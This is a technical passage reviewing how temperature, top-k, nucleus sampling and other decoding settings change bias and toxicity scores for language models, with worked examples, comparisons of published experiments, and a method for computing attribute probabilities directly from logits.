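Decoding settings act on individual tokens, so they can distort a stereotype distribution, which is defined over attributes that several tokens may express. Suppose a model is equally likely to call a woman a nurse, with one token of probability 0.3, or some kind of manager, with three tokens of probability 0.1 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving nurse a weight of 0.09 and the three manager tokens a combined weight of 0.03. The sampled text then mentions nurses three times as often as managers, only because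 the probability of a manager was split across three tokens.

### More text gives a better estimate of the altered rate

Suppose group B's negative rate is 30% under the model's own distribution, and a researcher estimates it from text sampled with k = 4. The estimate has the usual sampling error, plus a shift of 12.4 points that doesn't depend on the number of generations. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the estimate and 30%.

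| Generations | Typical error without truncation | Typical error with top-k, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 points | 14.5 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 12.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 12.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 12.4 points |

Confidence intervals do not account for the shift. If 25 generations produce a rate close to 17.6%, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 33% and still includes the model's own rate of 30%. With 1,000 generations, the interval runs from about 15% to 20% and excludes that rate.

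A researcher who knows the token probabilities can in principle correct for temperature by weighting each sampled text, as in importance sampling. Weighting cannot correct for truncation, because the excluded texts never appear in the sample.

Researchers may also truncate the distribution without intending to. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for a widely used open-source library, lists a default temperature and top-p of 1.0, which leave the distribution unchanged, but a default top-k of 50. A researcher who turns on sampling and keeps the other defaults may therefore draw from only 50 tokens at each step. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that such defaults could make the truncation in part of their study stricter than the settings they list.

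### When one group's distribution is more concentrated

In the example, top-k and nucleus sampling affect the groups differently because group A's probabilities are more concentrated. *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* (2025) tested whether real models' next-token distributions differ between groups in this way. Such differences could explain the earlier finding that models write more uniform text about Black Americans and women than about White Americans and men.

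The researchers gave models 60 computer-generated faces that people perceive as Black or White men or women. They asked for 50 short stories about each face and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They used these probabilities to calculate entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

For GPT-4 Turbo, average entropy was 1.07 for White faces and 0.039 lower for Black faces. It was 1.06 for men and 0.022 lower for women. The differences for Llama 3.2 were in the same directions but larger, at 0.055 by race and 0.087 by gender.

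The pattern did not hold for the other two models. GPT-4o mini's average entropy did not differ significantly by race or gender. Ovis1.6 had higher entropy for Black faces than for White faces, and no significant difference by gender.

If one group's distribution is more concentrated, a fixed k will usually remove less probability from it, and a fixed p will usually keep fewer of its tokens. The study did not test truncation, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. The differences in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 are 2% to 9% of average entropy, while group A's entropy in the invented example is 16% lower than group B's. But an average over every position in a story could hide larger differences at the few positions where the model chooses an occupation or an insult.

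Whether these settings raise or lower a bias score also depends on which tokens are unlikely. If truncation removes mostly neutral tokens, the negative rate rises.

### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Researchers sometimes lower the temperature so that repeated runs agree more closely. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature. He argues that it can shift the average score and can turn noise that repeated generations would remove into variation between prompts, which more generations can't remove. His two numerical examples use true-or-false questions with one-token answers. In a bias test, the score could be the probability that the model chooses the stereotypical answer.

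In one example, a model's probability of giving the first of two answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, so every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below one half becomes 0. The average stays at one half, but the variance between prompts triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

Sampling at temperature zero does not reduce the total variance, which is 1/4, the same as with one generation per prompt at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 1, more generations per prompt could bring the variance down towards 1/12. At temperature zero they would not reduce it, because every repetition gives the same answer.

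In his other example, the probability of the stereotypical answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across prompts, so it averages 2/3 at a temperature of 1. Three quarters of the prompts have a probability above one half, so the average rises to 3/4 at temperature zero. The variance between prompts grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With 100 prompts, the standard error would rise from 1.9 to 4.3 points, and the estimate would be 8.3 points too high on average.

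Wang's CRUXEval results fit the argument, because the total noise was about the same at the lower temperature as at the higher one.

Decoding settings can greatly change the results for individual prompts while barely changing the average. When Che and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for stories about people in 60 occupations, greedy decoding raised the overall share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But greedy decoding gives the same story every time for a given prompt, so a prompt that had produced both women and men would now produce only one or the other.

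### When the altered distribution is the right target

For an audit of a writing assistant that always uses nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, the correct rates in the example are 10.9% and 25.5%, not 18% and 30%. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a tool that calculates guaranteed bounds on the probabilities of a model's outputs. The tool likewise treats the decoding settings as part of the "effective distribution" it checks, and requires only that they stay the same throughout generation.

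Fixed settings are common in commercial models, which strengthens the case for this approach. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message rejecting any temperature other than the default of 1. Outside researchers often can't sample from such models under other settings, and most users will never see the text those settings would produce.

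Results from an audit that uses the provider's decoding settings apply only to those settings. If the audit finds no insults about a group, the model may give them almost no probability, or the provider's truncation may be removing them. Users are equally protected in both cases, but a later change to the settings could bring the insults back even if the model stays the same.

The argument is weaker for open models, because anyone who runs one can change its settings. Many users will run Llama 3.3 70B Instruct at its defaults, but others can raise the temperature or turn off truncation. A study that aims to cover all these users needs to report results for the unmodified distribution as well as the defaults.

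## What experiments find when decoding settings are changed

Researchers test the effect of decoding settings by keeping a model and its prompts fixed, changing the settings, and scoring the new text. In base models released between 2018 and 2021, such changes could double the share of negative text about a group or reverse which of two groups fared worse. Experiments on recent instruction-tuned models have mostly found smaller effects, but they also used different tasks and scores, so instruction tuning may not be the reason.

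### Four decoding methods compared

Most experiments on the tone of open-ended text date from 2021 and 2022. They show how decoding settings can affect a bias score, but their percentages do not apply to current models.

In their 2021 survey, Sheng and colleagues compared four decoding methods on GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, three base models with 110 to 117 million parameters. Greedy decoding and beam search involve no randomness. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts (here 16) and returns the most probable one at the end. The other two methods were top-k sampling with k = 40 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95.

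For regard, they scored 1,000 texts per group from each sampling method. The table gives the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard.

| Group in the prompt | Top-k | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 35% | 46% |
| White | 24% | 36% |
| Man | 31% | 36% |
| Woman | 21% | 30% |
| Gay | 53% | 53% |
| Straight | 18% | 31% |

Nucleus sampling produced more negative text than top-k sampling about five of the six groups, but the gap narrowed in every pair, from 11 to 10 points by race, from 10 to 6 by gender, and from 35 to 22 by sexual orientation. The standard error of each change is about 3 points, so only the change for sexual orientation is clearly larger than sampling error. The survey describes nucleus sampling as less biased yet more negative than top-k.

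The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 with top-k sampling but did not report one for nucleus sampling, so temperature could explain some or all of the difference between the two results.

Greedy decoding and beam search would have produced only ten texts from the ten prompts per group, too few for a regard score. For sentiment, the researchers had 2,019 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in African American English and the other in White-aligned English, and generated one text from each prompt. After the prompts in African American English, 14% of GPT-2's texts were negative and 18% were positive with beam search, compared with 20% and 31% with nucleus sampling, which produced fewer neutral texts. The share of negative texts differed between the dialects by at most 3 percentage points under any of the four methods, so decoding changed GPT-2's tone much more than it changed the disparity.

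The methods without randomness seemed less biased on a third score, which measures how much sentiment changes when a prompt names a different country, occupation or person. GPT-2 scored 0.19 with greedy decoding and beam search, 0.32 with top-k and 0.36 with nucleus sampling. But the researchers drew only one text per prompt, and two random texts usually differ in sentiment even if the model treats both names alike. Because the score uses absolute differences, this noise raises it under sampling but not under greedy decoding. Sheng and colleagues warn that diversity may be a confounding factor. GPT-2 used 845 different words in the beam-search texts for this test and 3,443 in the nucleus-sampling texts.

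### Changing one setting at a time

Dhamala and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of the period, using GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters built to resemble GPT-3. For each prompt, they drew 100 generations at each of 25 settings of p, k or temperature. They cut each generation to a single sentence and compared groups defined by gender, race, religion and sexual orientation.

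When only k was changed, from 10 to 2,000, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard ranged from 16.5% to 36.8% for prompts about Asian people, from 17.4% to 36.3% for Christians and from 17.6% to 31.8% for straight people. If each group had ten templates, as in the original prompt set, each rate is based on 1,000 texts and has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so sampling error can't explain a range of 20 points.

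Negative text became more common as p, k or temperature rose, while the average gap between related groups shrank. The paper gives two examples:

| Model and setting | Less negative group | More negative group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, low temperature | women, 15.6% | men, 26.6% | 11.0 points | 1.71 |
| GPT-2, high temperature | women, 28.1% | men, 32.9% | 4.8 points | 1.17 |
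| GPT-Neo, low p | Christians, 14.2% | atheists, 37.6% | 23.4 points | 2.65 |
| GPT-Neo, high p | Christians, 34.9% | atheists, 45.5% | 10.6 points | 1.30 |

The gap between the groups shrank as p rose because text about the better-treated group got worse faster than text about the other group. Based on these results, a developer would choose a low p to minimize negative text or a high p to treat the groups more equally.

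To find the cause, the researchers counted words from a list of 4,783 negative ones. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of negative words in text about Christians from 0.34% to 1.67%, but in text about atheists only from 2.26% to 2.63%. This suggests that negative words about Christians mostly have low probabilities, so a small p removes them, while many negative words about atheists are likely enough to remain. The same pattern appeared with groups A and B in the invented example.

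Some rankings also reversed. In GPT-2's text, Christians fared better than Muslims on negative sentiment when p was below about 0.65, and worse when it was higher. For GPT-Neo, the order of Black and White people reversed near k = 250. Two studies of the same model with the same prompts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group is at a disadvantage if one used p = 0.5 and the other p = 0.9. Near the setting where the order reverses, the two groups' rates are almost equal, so which group appears to fare better can also be due to chance.

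More varied text was also more negative. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of three-word sequences, and for the templates the correlation between this entropy and the negative share was above 0.83 under every decoding method. They found no such link with quality, which crowd workers rated on a six-point scale, but there may be one. In their results, seven of the twelve correlations between quality and negativity were between −0.60 and −0.88, so higher-rated text tended to be less negative.

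Classifiers may find more negative text at looser settings because they mistake clumsy text for negative text. Dhamala and colleagues tested this by swapping words at random in 1,489 highly rated sentences. With half of the words swapped, the share with negative regard fell from 23.9% to 21.7%, so scrambled word order can't explain the increase. The test did not cover other faults, such as words unrelated to the prompt.

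### Text length and the choice of classifier

Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-2 continue sentence openings from Wikipedia articles about men and women, varying both the length limit and the temperature. With 10 new tokens per text, the text about men was more toxic at a temperature of 0.6, and the text about women was more toxic at 1.0.

At the default temperature, the ratio of women's toxicity to men's rose from 1.07 with 10 tokens to 1.43 with 50, while the ratio for sentiment hardly changed. The rise in toxicity may be partly because the researchers scored the prompt and the continuation together. With only ten new tokens, much of the scored text is the Wikipedia prompt, which brings the ratio closer to the ratio for the prompts alone.

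With 10-token continuations, text generated from prompts about Sikhism was 18 times as toxic as text generated from prompts about Hinduism, but with 40-token continuations it was 3.8 times as toxic. The ratio of 18 probably reflects how close the Hinduism average was to zero more than how badly the model treats Sikhism. Greedy decoding also gave unusually high ratios for gender, but those were calculated from only one text per prompt.

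For GPT-3, the choice of classifier mattered more than the decoding settings. The researchers tried temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 with 10 and 30 tokens, and scored the Wikipedia continuations with two toxicity classifiers:

| Classifier | Lowest ratio, women to men | Highest ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Perspective API | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Changing the decoding settings never reversed the direction of the measured bias under either classifier, but switching classifiers reversed it at every setting. The decoding settings had more effect with short templates such as "The woman is the most". With these templates, the Detoxify ratio rose from 1.22 at a temperature of 1.0 and 10 tokens to 1.88 at 0.6 and 30 tokens. Each prompt had only five generations, so part of that increase may be due to chance.

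### When looser settings reduce toxicity

The effect of a decoding setting depends on how high the model ranks toxic tokens, which can change with the prompt. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) compared 5,000 story prompts with 5,000 of the most toxic openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They generated one text of up to 200 tokens from each prompt, using a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and CTRL, a base model with 1.6 billion. They scored the continuations without the prompts.

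On the story prompts, average toxicity rose with k and temperature. Raising p made no difference until p reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL. The researchers conclude that toxic tokens mostly lie in the least likely 10% of the probability mass for GPT-2 and the least likely 20% for CTRL. On the toxic openings the trends reversed, because toxic tokens were among the most likely ones and higher settings allowed milder alternatives to be sampled.

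The experiment measured the text's toxicity, not differences between social groups, but it suggests one way a disparity could shrink. If a model ranks insults high after prompts about one group and low after prompts about another, loosening the decoding settings may reduce toxicity for the first group and increase it for the second.

Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, mostly found that looser settings made text less negative. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of GPT-Neo and three sizes of GPT-3 on templates about Black and White people. For each of ten prompts per group, they drew 150 texts of 50 tokens at every setting and computed the Spearman correlation between the setting and the share of toxic or negative texts. With k fixed at 50, the correlations between temperature and toxicity for one set of prompts about Black people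 were −0.90, −0.99 and −0.92 in the three open models (GPT-2 and the two GPT-Neo models). Raising p at a temperature of 0.9 also reduced toxicity in these models. Changing p at a temperature of 0.3 had no consistent effect, nor did changing k at either temperature. They dismissed a few significant correlations in the opposite direction as chance results.

Their explanation is that a higher temperature makes neutral tokens more likely relative to negative ones. That is plausible if the negative tokens rank near the top, as they did with the toxic openings.

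### Why the two 2022 studies disagree

Das and Balke call top-k "agnostic" to bias, while Dhamala and colleagues found that changing k could double the share of negative text. Part of the difference comes from the range of k tested, since Das and Balke tried six values from 10 to 110, while Dhamala and colleagues went up to 2,000. Xu and colleagues also found little difference between small values of k. GPT-2's average toxicity on story prompts was 0.216 at k = 10, 0.206 at k = 20 and 0.209 at k = 40.

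The statistical test was also weak. With only six values of k, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. At a temperature of 0.9, the three open models had correlations between k and toxicity of −0.60, −0.49 and −0.94 for the prompts about Black people. All three are negative, which hints that toxicity falls as k rises, but the test was unlikely to confirm this. The paper gives a p-value of 0.1 for the correlation of −0.94, but with six points it should be about 0.02 or less, which is significant. A Spearman correlation also measures only how consistently a score rises or falls, so it can't show the size of the change.

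The two studies found opposite trends for temperature and p, and the range of k cannot explain this difference. The model and the prompts are unlikely causes, because both studies tested the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and used the same kind of templates mentioning Black and White people. Toxicity and regard are different scores, but the studies also disagree about negative sentiment, which both measured with VADER, though with different thresholds.

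Text length may be part of the explanation. At low temperatures, base models often repeat themselves, as Holtzman and colleagues found for greedy decoding. A 50-token text that starts with an insult may keep repeating it, which makes a toxic or negative label more likely. Dhamala and colleagues scored one sentence and would have missed most of the repetition. Neither paper varied length and score separately, so this remains a guess.

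Another apparent contradiction comes from comparing different quantities. Sheng and colleagues concluded that beam search is the least biased decoding method, based on scores for the difference between groups. Das and Balke measured the toxicity of text about one group at a time, and found that GPT-2 produced more toxic text with a beam width above 20 than under any sampling setting they tried. They present this as evidence against Sheng and colleagues' conclusion, but both results can hold, because a decoding method can produce very toxic text about every group with no disparity between groups. The high scores also appeared only for toxicity, not for negative sentiment.

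The papers also recommend different settings. Das and Balke divided a quality score by a bias score, based on people's ratings of ten texts per setting. They found the best balance at p between 0.6 and 0.7 and a temperature of 0.7. Xu and colleagues prefer p between 0.8 and 0.9, or k between 20 and 40. Dhamala and colleagues concluded that no decoding method is best once each is well tuned.

### Smaller effects in instruction-tuned models

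Recent experiments more often ask a chat model to write a story, make a choice or give a rating than to complete a sentence. For example, Che and colleagues found that greedy decoding slightly raised the share of female protagonists in Qwen2.5-7B's stories, from about 79% to 82%.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no overall effect of temperature on a medical task. The researchers wrote 50 patient descriptions from 44 specialties without mentioning the patient's sex, and chose cases where sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model had to answer "male" or "female". Each model saw every description ten times at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

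The models differed greatly. At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4o-mini answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 59% and Gemini 36%. Temperature had no detectable effect (p = 0.95). With 2,000 answers at each temperature, the experiment would probably have detected a change of 4 or 5 percentage points in the overall rate.

The paper nevertheless reports a significant interaction between model and temperature, meaning that temperature affects some models differently from others. The test statistic for that claim, 364.8, covers all differences among the twelve combinations of model and temperature, and differences between models alone account for 363.6 of it. The remaining 1.2 provides no evidence that temperature affected any model differently from the others.

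Temperature did matter in another part of the study, where the models listed five likely diagnoses for male and female versions of the same patient. For GPT-4o-mini, the overlap between the male and female lists (shared diagnoses as a fraction of all those named) fell from 0.76 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.50 at 1.0. Claude's fell from 0.78 to 0.62, and the other two models changed less. The researchers conclude that random sampling amplifies the effect of the patient's sex. However, a higher temperature makes any two lists less alike, including two lists for the same man. Because the researchers compared only male lists with female ones, their results can't separate the effect of sex from this ordinary variation. Comparing two sets of lists for the same sex would give the missing baseline.

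Decoding settings also affect the results of a test of agreement with stereotypes. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) studied bias in the context of Nepal with seven chat models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each model rated its agreement with a stereotypical sentence and an opposing one from 0 to 100. The main score is the share of pairs in which the stereotype got the higher rating. Across 405 pairs, this share rose from 0.364 to 0.414 as top-p increased from 0.3 to 0.85, and from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature increased from 0 to 1.

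The researchers interpret the increase as stronger bias, but random noise in the ratings would also produce it. A model that gave random ratings would prefer the stereotype in about half of the pairs. These models preferred it in fewer than half, so adding noise moves the share up towards 0.5. Noise can also raise the share by breaking ties, which count as unbiased. The average size of the preference rose from 25 to 27 points as temperature increased, but that average includes only pairs where the model preferred the stereotype, so noise would raise it too.

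The models also continued the first six tokens of each sentence, and the share of stereotypical continuations stayed between 74.0% and 75.5% at all settings. This stability is hard to interpret because the score cannot have been computed as described. A continuation is supposed to count as stereotypical only if its word similarity to the original sentence exceeds 0.7, but the average similarity was about 0.22, so at most 32% of the continuations could pass the threshold.

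The study's main experiment also confounds decoding settings with sentence pairs, because the researchers gave each setting its own batches of pairs. The figures above come from a separate test that used the same 405 pairs for every setting.

Su and colleagues asked six models whether men or women are more likely to be found in each of 62 urban spaces, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The share of "men" answers typically changed by 0.05 or less in five models, and by 0.23 in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model. But each share came from only ten answers, and if a model's answers are evenly split, two samples of ten will differ by about 0.18 on average even at the same temperature. DeepSeek's answers favored one gender significantly in only 32 of the 62 spaces, fewer than for any other model, so much of its apparent sensitivity to temperature could be sampling error.

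### Do narrower distributions explain the smaller effects?

One possible explanation is that instruction tuning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, which leaves decoding settings little to change. The arithmetic supports the second half of this idea. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers. The table shows how often it gives the more likely answer at three temperatures:

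| Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Temperature matters most when the model has a moderate preference, because an answer that already has a probability of 99% can gain only one more percentage point.

Some of the results fit this pattern. In the test by Su and colleagues, Phi-3's answers did not change at all with temperature, and they were also the most one-sided of any model's, with a significant preference in all 62 spaces. In the clinical study, at a temperature of 0.5, all four models answered "female" every time for psychiatry, rheumatology and hematology, and "male" every time for cardiology and urology. The study's counts were also more alike across temperatures than independent draws at each model's average rate would be. This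 would happen if each model gave nearly the same answer every time for a particular patient.

The falling overlap between GPT-4o-mini's lists of diagnoses fits less well with these results. It suggests that a tuned model can give a wide range of answers when the task is open. A model whose forced-choice answers vary little may still vary in its longer answers.

The stable average in the clinical study could also hide changes for individual patients. If a model answers "female" 60% of the time for half of the patients and 40% for the rest, lowering the temperature to 0.2 changes these rates to 88% and 12%, but the overall rate stays at 50%. Qwen2.5-7B's 3-point change could occur if nearly every prompt almost always produced the same gender, or if 82% of the prompts produced a woman 90% of the time and the rest did so 28% of the time.

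None of this shows that tuning is what made the answers one-sided. Su and colleagues compared the token probabilities of Llama 3 8B before and after instruction tuning, and found that tuning weakened some associations between gender and space and left the main ones in place. They did not test both versions under a range of decoding settings. The older and newer decoding experiments differ in much more than tuning:

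| Study | Models | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhamala and colleagues | base | continue a sentence | negative regard and sentiment |
| Das and Balke | base | continue a sentence | toxicity and negative sentiment |
| Xu and colleagues | base | continue a story prompt or toxic opening | toxicity |
| Tsintsiper and colleagues | instruction-tuned | choose "male" or "female"; list diagnoses | share of answers; overlap of lists |
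| Pandey and Chhetri | instruction-tuned | rate agreement; continue a sentence | preference for the stereotype; word similarity |
| Su and colleagues | instruction-tuned | choose "men" or "women" | share of answers |
| Che and colleagues | instruction-tuned | write a story | protagonist's gender |

The task alone could produce smaller effects. When two answers hold nearly all the probability, top-k sampling gives almost the same result with k = 10 as with k = 2,000. In open text, the same change makes many more words available at every step, and the effects accumulate over the text. How the text is scored also matters, because a protagonist's gender may depend on a single early pronoun, while one insult anywhere can make a text count as toxic.

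A fairer test would run a base model and its instruction-tuned version with the same prompts, settings and scoring, and report the change for each prompt as well as the average. It would also use open-ended text, since truncation may have little effect on a forced choice in either version.

### A large effect in diffusion models

Decoding settings can still matter after instruction tuning. Che and colleagues found that they had large effects in tuned diffusion models. These models fill in blanks over several steps, so decoding involves choosing both the tokens at each step and which positions to fill permanently.

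By default, the diffusion model LLaDA draws a token for every blank, keeps the draws with the highest probability, and redraws the rest later. If "he" is more likely than "she" at some position, the program is more likely to discard a "she" than a "he". The researchers estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely option by about 2.3, which would reduce the less likely option's chance from 40% to 22%.

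In stories about managers, LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a female protagonist, but only 21% of the stories had one. Favoring the more likely option would have increased the share of women, so it can't explain this gap. The researchers point to the order in which the program fills the blanks. It starts with the positions where the model is most confident, which tends to produce a context that suits a man before any pronoun appears. For prompts where the model's probabilities were balanced, the share of male protagonists rose from 55% when the program filled one position per step to 80% when it filled four.

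Changing the temperature did not remove the exaggeration in LLaDA's stories. The researchers compared the log-odds of a female protagonist in the stories with the log-odds under the model's own distribution. A slope of 1 means that the stories follow the model's distribution, and a higher slope means that they exaggerate whichever gender is more likely for an occupation. The slope was 1.80 at a temperature of 0.5 with p = 0.9. Those two settings account for part of the exaggeration, because a rule that chose positions without looking at the drawn tokens still gave a slope of 1.53. But without truncation, the slope under the default rule never fell below 1.4 as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.3. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation would reproduce the distribution of a model that writes from left to right, but it did not reproduce LLaDA's.

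## Reading the probabilities from the logits

If a bias test depends only on the next word or on a short answer, researchers who can see the model's logits can calculate the probabilities directly instead of sampling. This removes the sampling error, and they can use the same logits to calculate how different decoding settings would change the result.

### From logits to attribute probabilities

Suppose a researcher wants to know which pronoun a model uses for nurses, and chooses the prompt "The nurse said that". The procedure has six steps:

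1. Run the model once on the prompt to get the logits for the next token.
2. Apply the softmax function over the whole vocabulary.
3. Add up the probabilities of the tokens that express each attribute. A vocabulary may have several tokens for one word, such as "she" and "She".
4. For a word of several tokens, multiply the probability of the first token by the conditional probability of each later one.
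5. Multiply by the probability that the word ends there.
6. Divide each attribute's probability by the total for all the candidate attributes.

Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.52, "he" 0.13, "they" 0.05 and all other tokens together 0.30. The probabilities of the three pronouns add up to 0.70, so their shares are 0.52/0.70 = 74%, 0.13/0.70 = 19% and 0.05/0.70 = 7%. Apart from rounding, these shares are exact for this prompt.

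With 25 generations, only about 17 would continue with one of the three pronouns, and the standard error of the share for "she" would be about 10 percentage points. More than a quarter of samples of this size would not contain "they". Reducing the standard error to 1 percentage point would take about 2,700 generations.

Researchers should report the total of 0.70 along with the shares. If the pronouns had a total probability of only 0.02 after another prompt, their shares would describe a rare kind of continuation.

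A word such as "babysitter" may be split into several tokens, and its probability is then the product of each token's probability given the text before it. If the first token, "babys", has a probability of 0.02 and "itter" follows it 95% of the time, the word has a probability of 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. A single run on the prompt followed by the whole word gives the logits at every position. Researchers call this teacher forcing because they supply the text instead of having the model generate it.

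The fifth step is needed because a token can be the start of a longer word or phrase. After "The woman worked as a", the token "nurse" may begin "nurse's aide". If "nurse" has a probability of 0.20 and "'s" follows it 10% of the time, the probability of "nurse" on its own is 0.18.

Kuchnik and colleagues ran into this problem when testing whether GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, could supply the last word of a passage. Some of its answers were only fragments, such as "J" for "Joran". The model got 41.6% of 500 passages right when any string of letters counted as an answer, and 65% in a version that required the text to end after the word. That requirement may explain only part of the gain because, according to Adamson and Song's *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025), the same version also limited answers to words from the passage, a restriction that raised the score to 56.6%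 by itself.

The division in the sixth step has to come last. Suppose a study compares "computer science" with "math" after "The woman was trained in". "Math" has a probability of 0.03. "Computer" has a probability of 0.06, but "science" follows it only half the time, so "computer science" also has a probability of 0.03, and each field has a share of 50%. A program that samples only from the permitted tokens at each step would choose "computer" twice as often as "math" and then have to add "science", which would give shares of 67% and 33%.

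### How much error this removes

Miller recommends using next-token probabilities whenever a test allows it. Reading the probability gives a prompt's true rate x directly, so the E[σ²]/K term in his variance formula disappears, leaving Var(x)/n. In his example of evenly spread rates, this reduces the variance by two-thirds, a reduction that repeated sampling can only approach.

Reading probabilities reduces the error more when rates are low and similar across prompts. In the earlier example, half the prompts had a rate of 5% and the other half 15%. With 100 prompts and one generation each, the standard error is 3 percentage points. If the next token decided the outcome, reading its probability would reduce the error to 0.5 points. Sampling one generation per prompt would take 3,600 prompts to reach the same error.

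Comparing two groups within the same templates also reduces variance more when there is no generation noise. In Miller's example of two sets of evenly spread rates with a correlation of 0.5, this pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third. With one sampled answer per prompt, it would cut the variance by only a sixth, because the generation noise in the two answers is independent.

The error from the choice of prompts remains. Miller also limits the method to tests in which the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

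### One run for many decoding settings

Temperature and truncation are calculations on the logits, so researchers can apply them after running the model. The table shows the results for the nurse example, assuming no other token is as likely as "they".

| Setting | she | he | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Temperature 2 | 55% | 28% | 17% |
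| Top-k, k = 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Dhamala and colleagues generated new text for each of their 25 decoding settings. For a test that depends only on the next word, one run of the model per prompt would have been enough for all 25.

The same approach works for longer strings. With top-k sampling, the researcher divides each token's probability by the total probability of the k most likely tokens at that position, then multiplies the results. Suppose "babys" has a probability of 0.02 and "itter" has a probability of 0.95 after it. Without truncation, the probability of "babysitter" is 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%. If the 40 most likely tokens have a total probability of 0.80 at the first position and 0.99 at the second, the probability with k = 40 is (0.02/0.80) × (0.95/0.99) = 2.4%.

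Researchers who study memorization use this calculation to measure how easily a model reproduces its training data. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) defines a measure based on the chance that a user extracts a passage at least once in n attempts. As with worst-case toxicity, that chance follows from the probability of success in one attempt, which researchers can obtain from a single query.

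Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the method to 200 books. They ran each model on 100-token passages without sampling any text. Using the first 50 tokens as the prompt, they calculated the probability that the model would generate the other 50 under top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1.

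Exact probabilities can reveal likely outputs that greedy decoding misses. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model with 13 billion parameters had a 14.3% chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different text, so a test that used it would have found no exact match. A bias test that uses greedy decoding (temperature zero) can likewise miss a stereotyped answer that is almost as likely as the top one.

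Exact string probabilities are most useful for short answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token text has a probability of only about 0.5%, and a 100-token text about 0.003%. A model may therefore insult a group often, even though any particular insulting paragraph has a probability near zero.

### Log-odds and paired sentences

Researchers often compare two attributes by their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For two tokens after the same prompt, this is simply the difference between their logits, because the sum in the softmax cancels out:

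log(P(she) / P(he)) = z(she) − z(he)

In the nurse example, the log-odds are ln(0.52/0.13) = 1.39. A temperature of 0.5 doubles this figure and one of 2 halves it, while truncation leaves it unchanged if both tokens remain.

To compare two occupations, a researcher subtracts one set of log-odds from the other. If a model assigns "she" a probability of 0.10 and "he" 0.40 after "The engineer said that", the log-odds of "she" over "he" are −1.39. If the odds after "The nurse said that" are 4 to 1, the difference in log-odds is 2.77, so the odds of "she" over "he" are 16 times as high for the nurse as for the engineer.

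When the prompt names the group, researchers usually compute log P(nurse | woman) − log P(nurse | man). This requires the full softmax for each prompt, because the normalizing sum differs between prompts. This log ratio can also exaggerate rare associations. Probabilities of 10% and 2% give a log ratio of 1.61, while 0.01% and 0.001% give 2.30, although few users would see the second difference. Researchers should therefore report the probabilities too.

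Another design compares whole sentences. Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025), in *AfriStereo*, surveyed 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria and collected 1,163 stereotypes. They paired each one with its opposite, such as "Women are caring" and "Women are uncaring", and calculated

bias score = log P(stereotype) − log P(opposite)

Their main measure is the share of pairs with a positive score, where 0.5 means no overall preference. They tested eleven open models, because commercial services such as GPT-5 and Claude did not provide the probabilities the design needs. Nine models significantly preferred the stereotypes. The five from 2023 and 2024 had shares between 0.70 and 0.78, and the four older general-purpose models had shares between 0.63 and 0.71.

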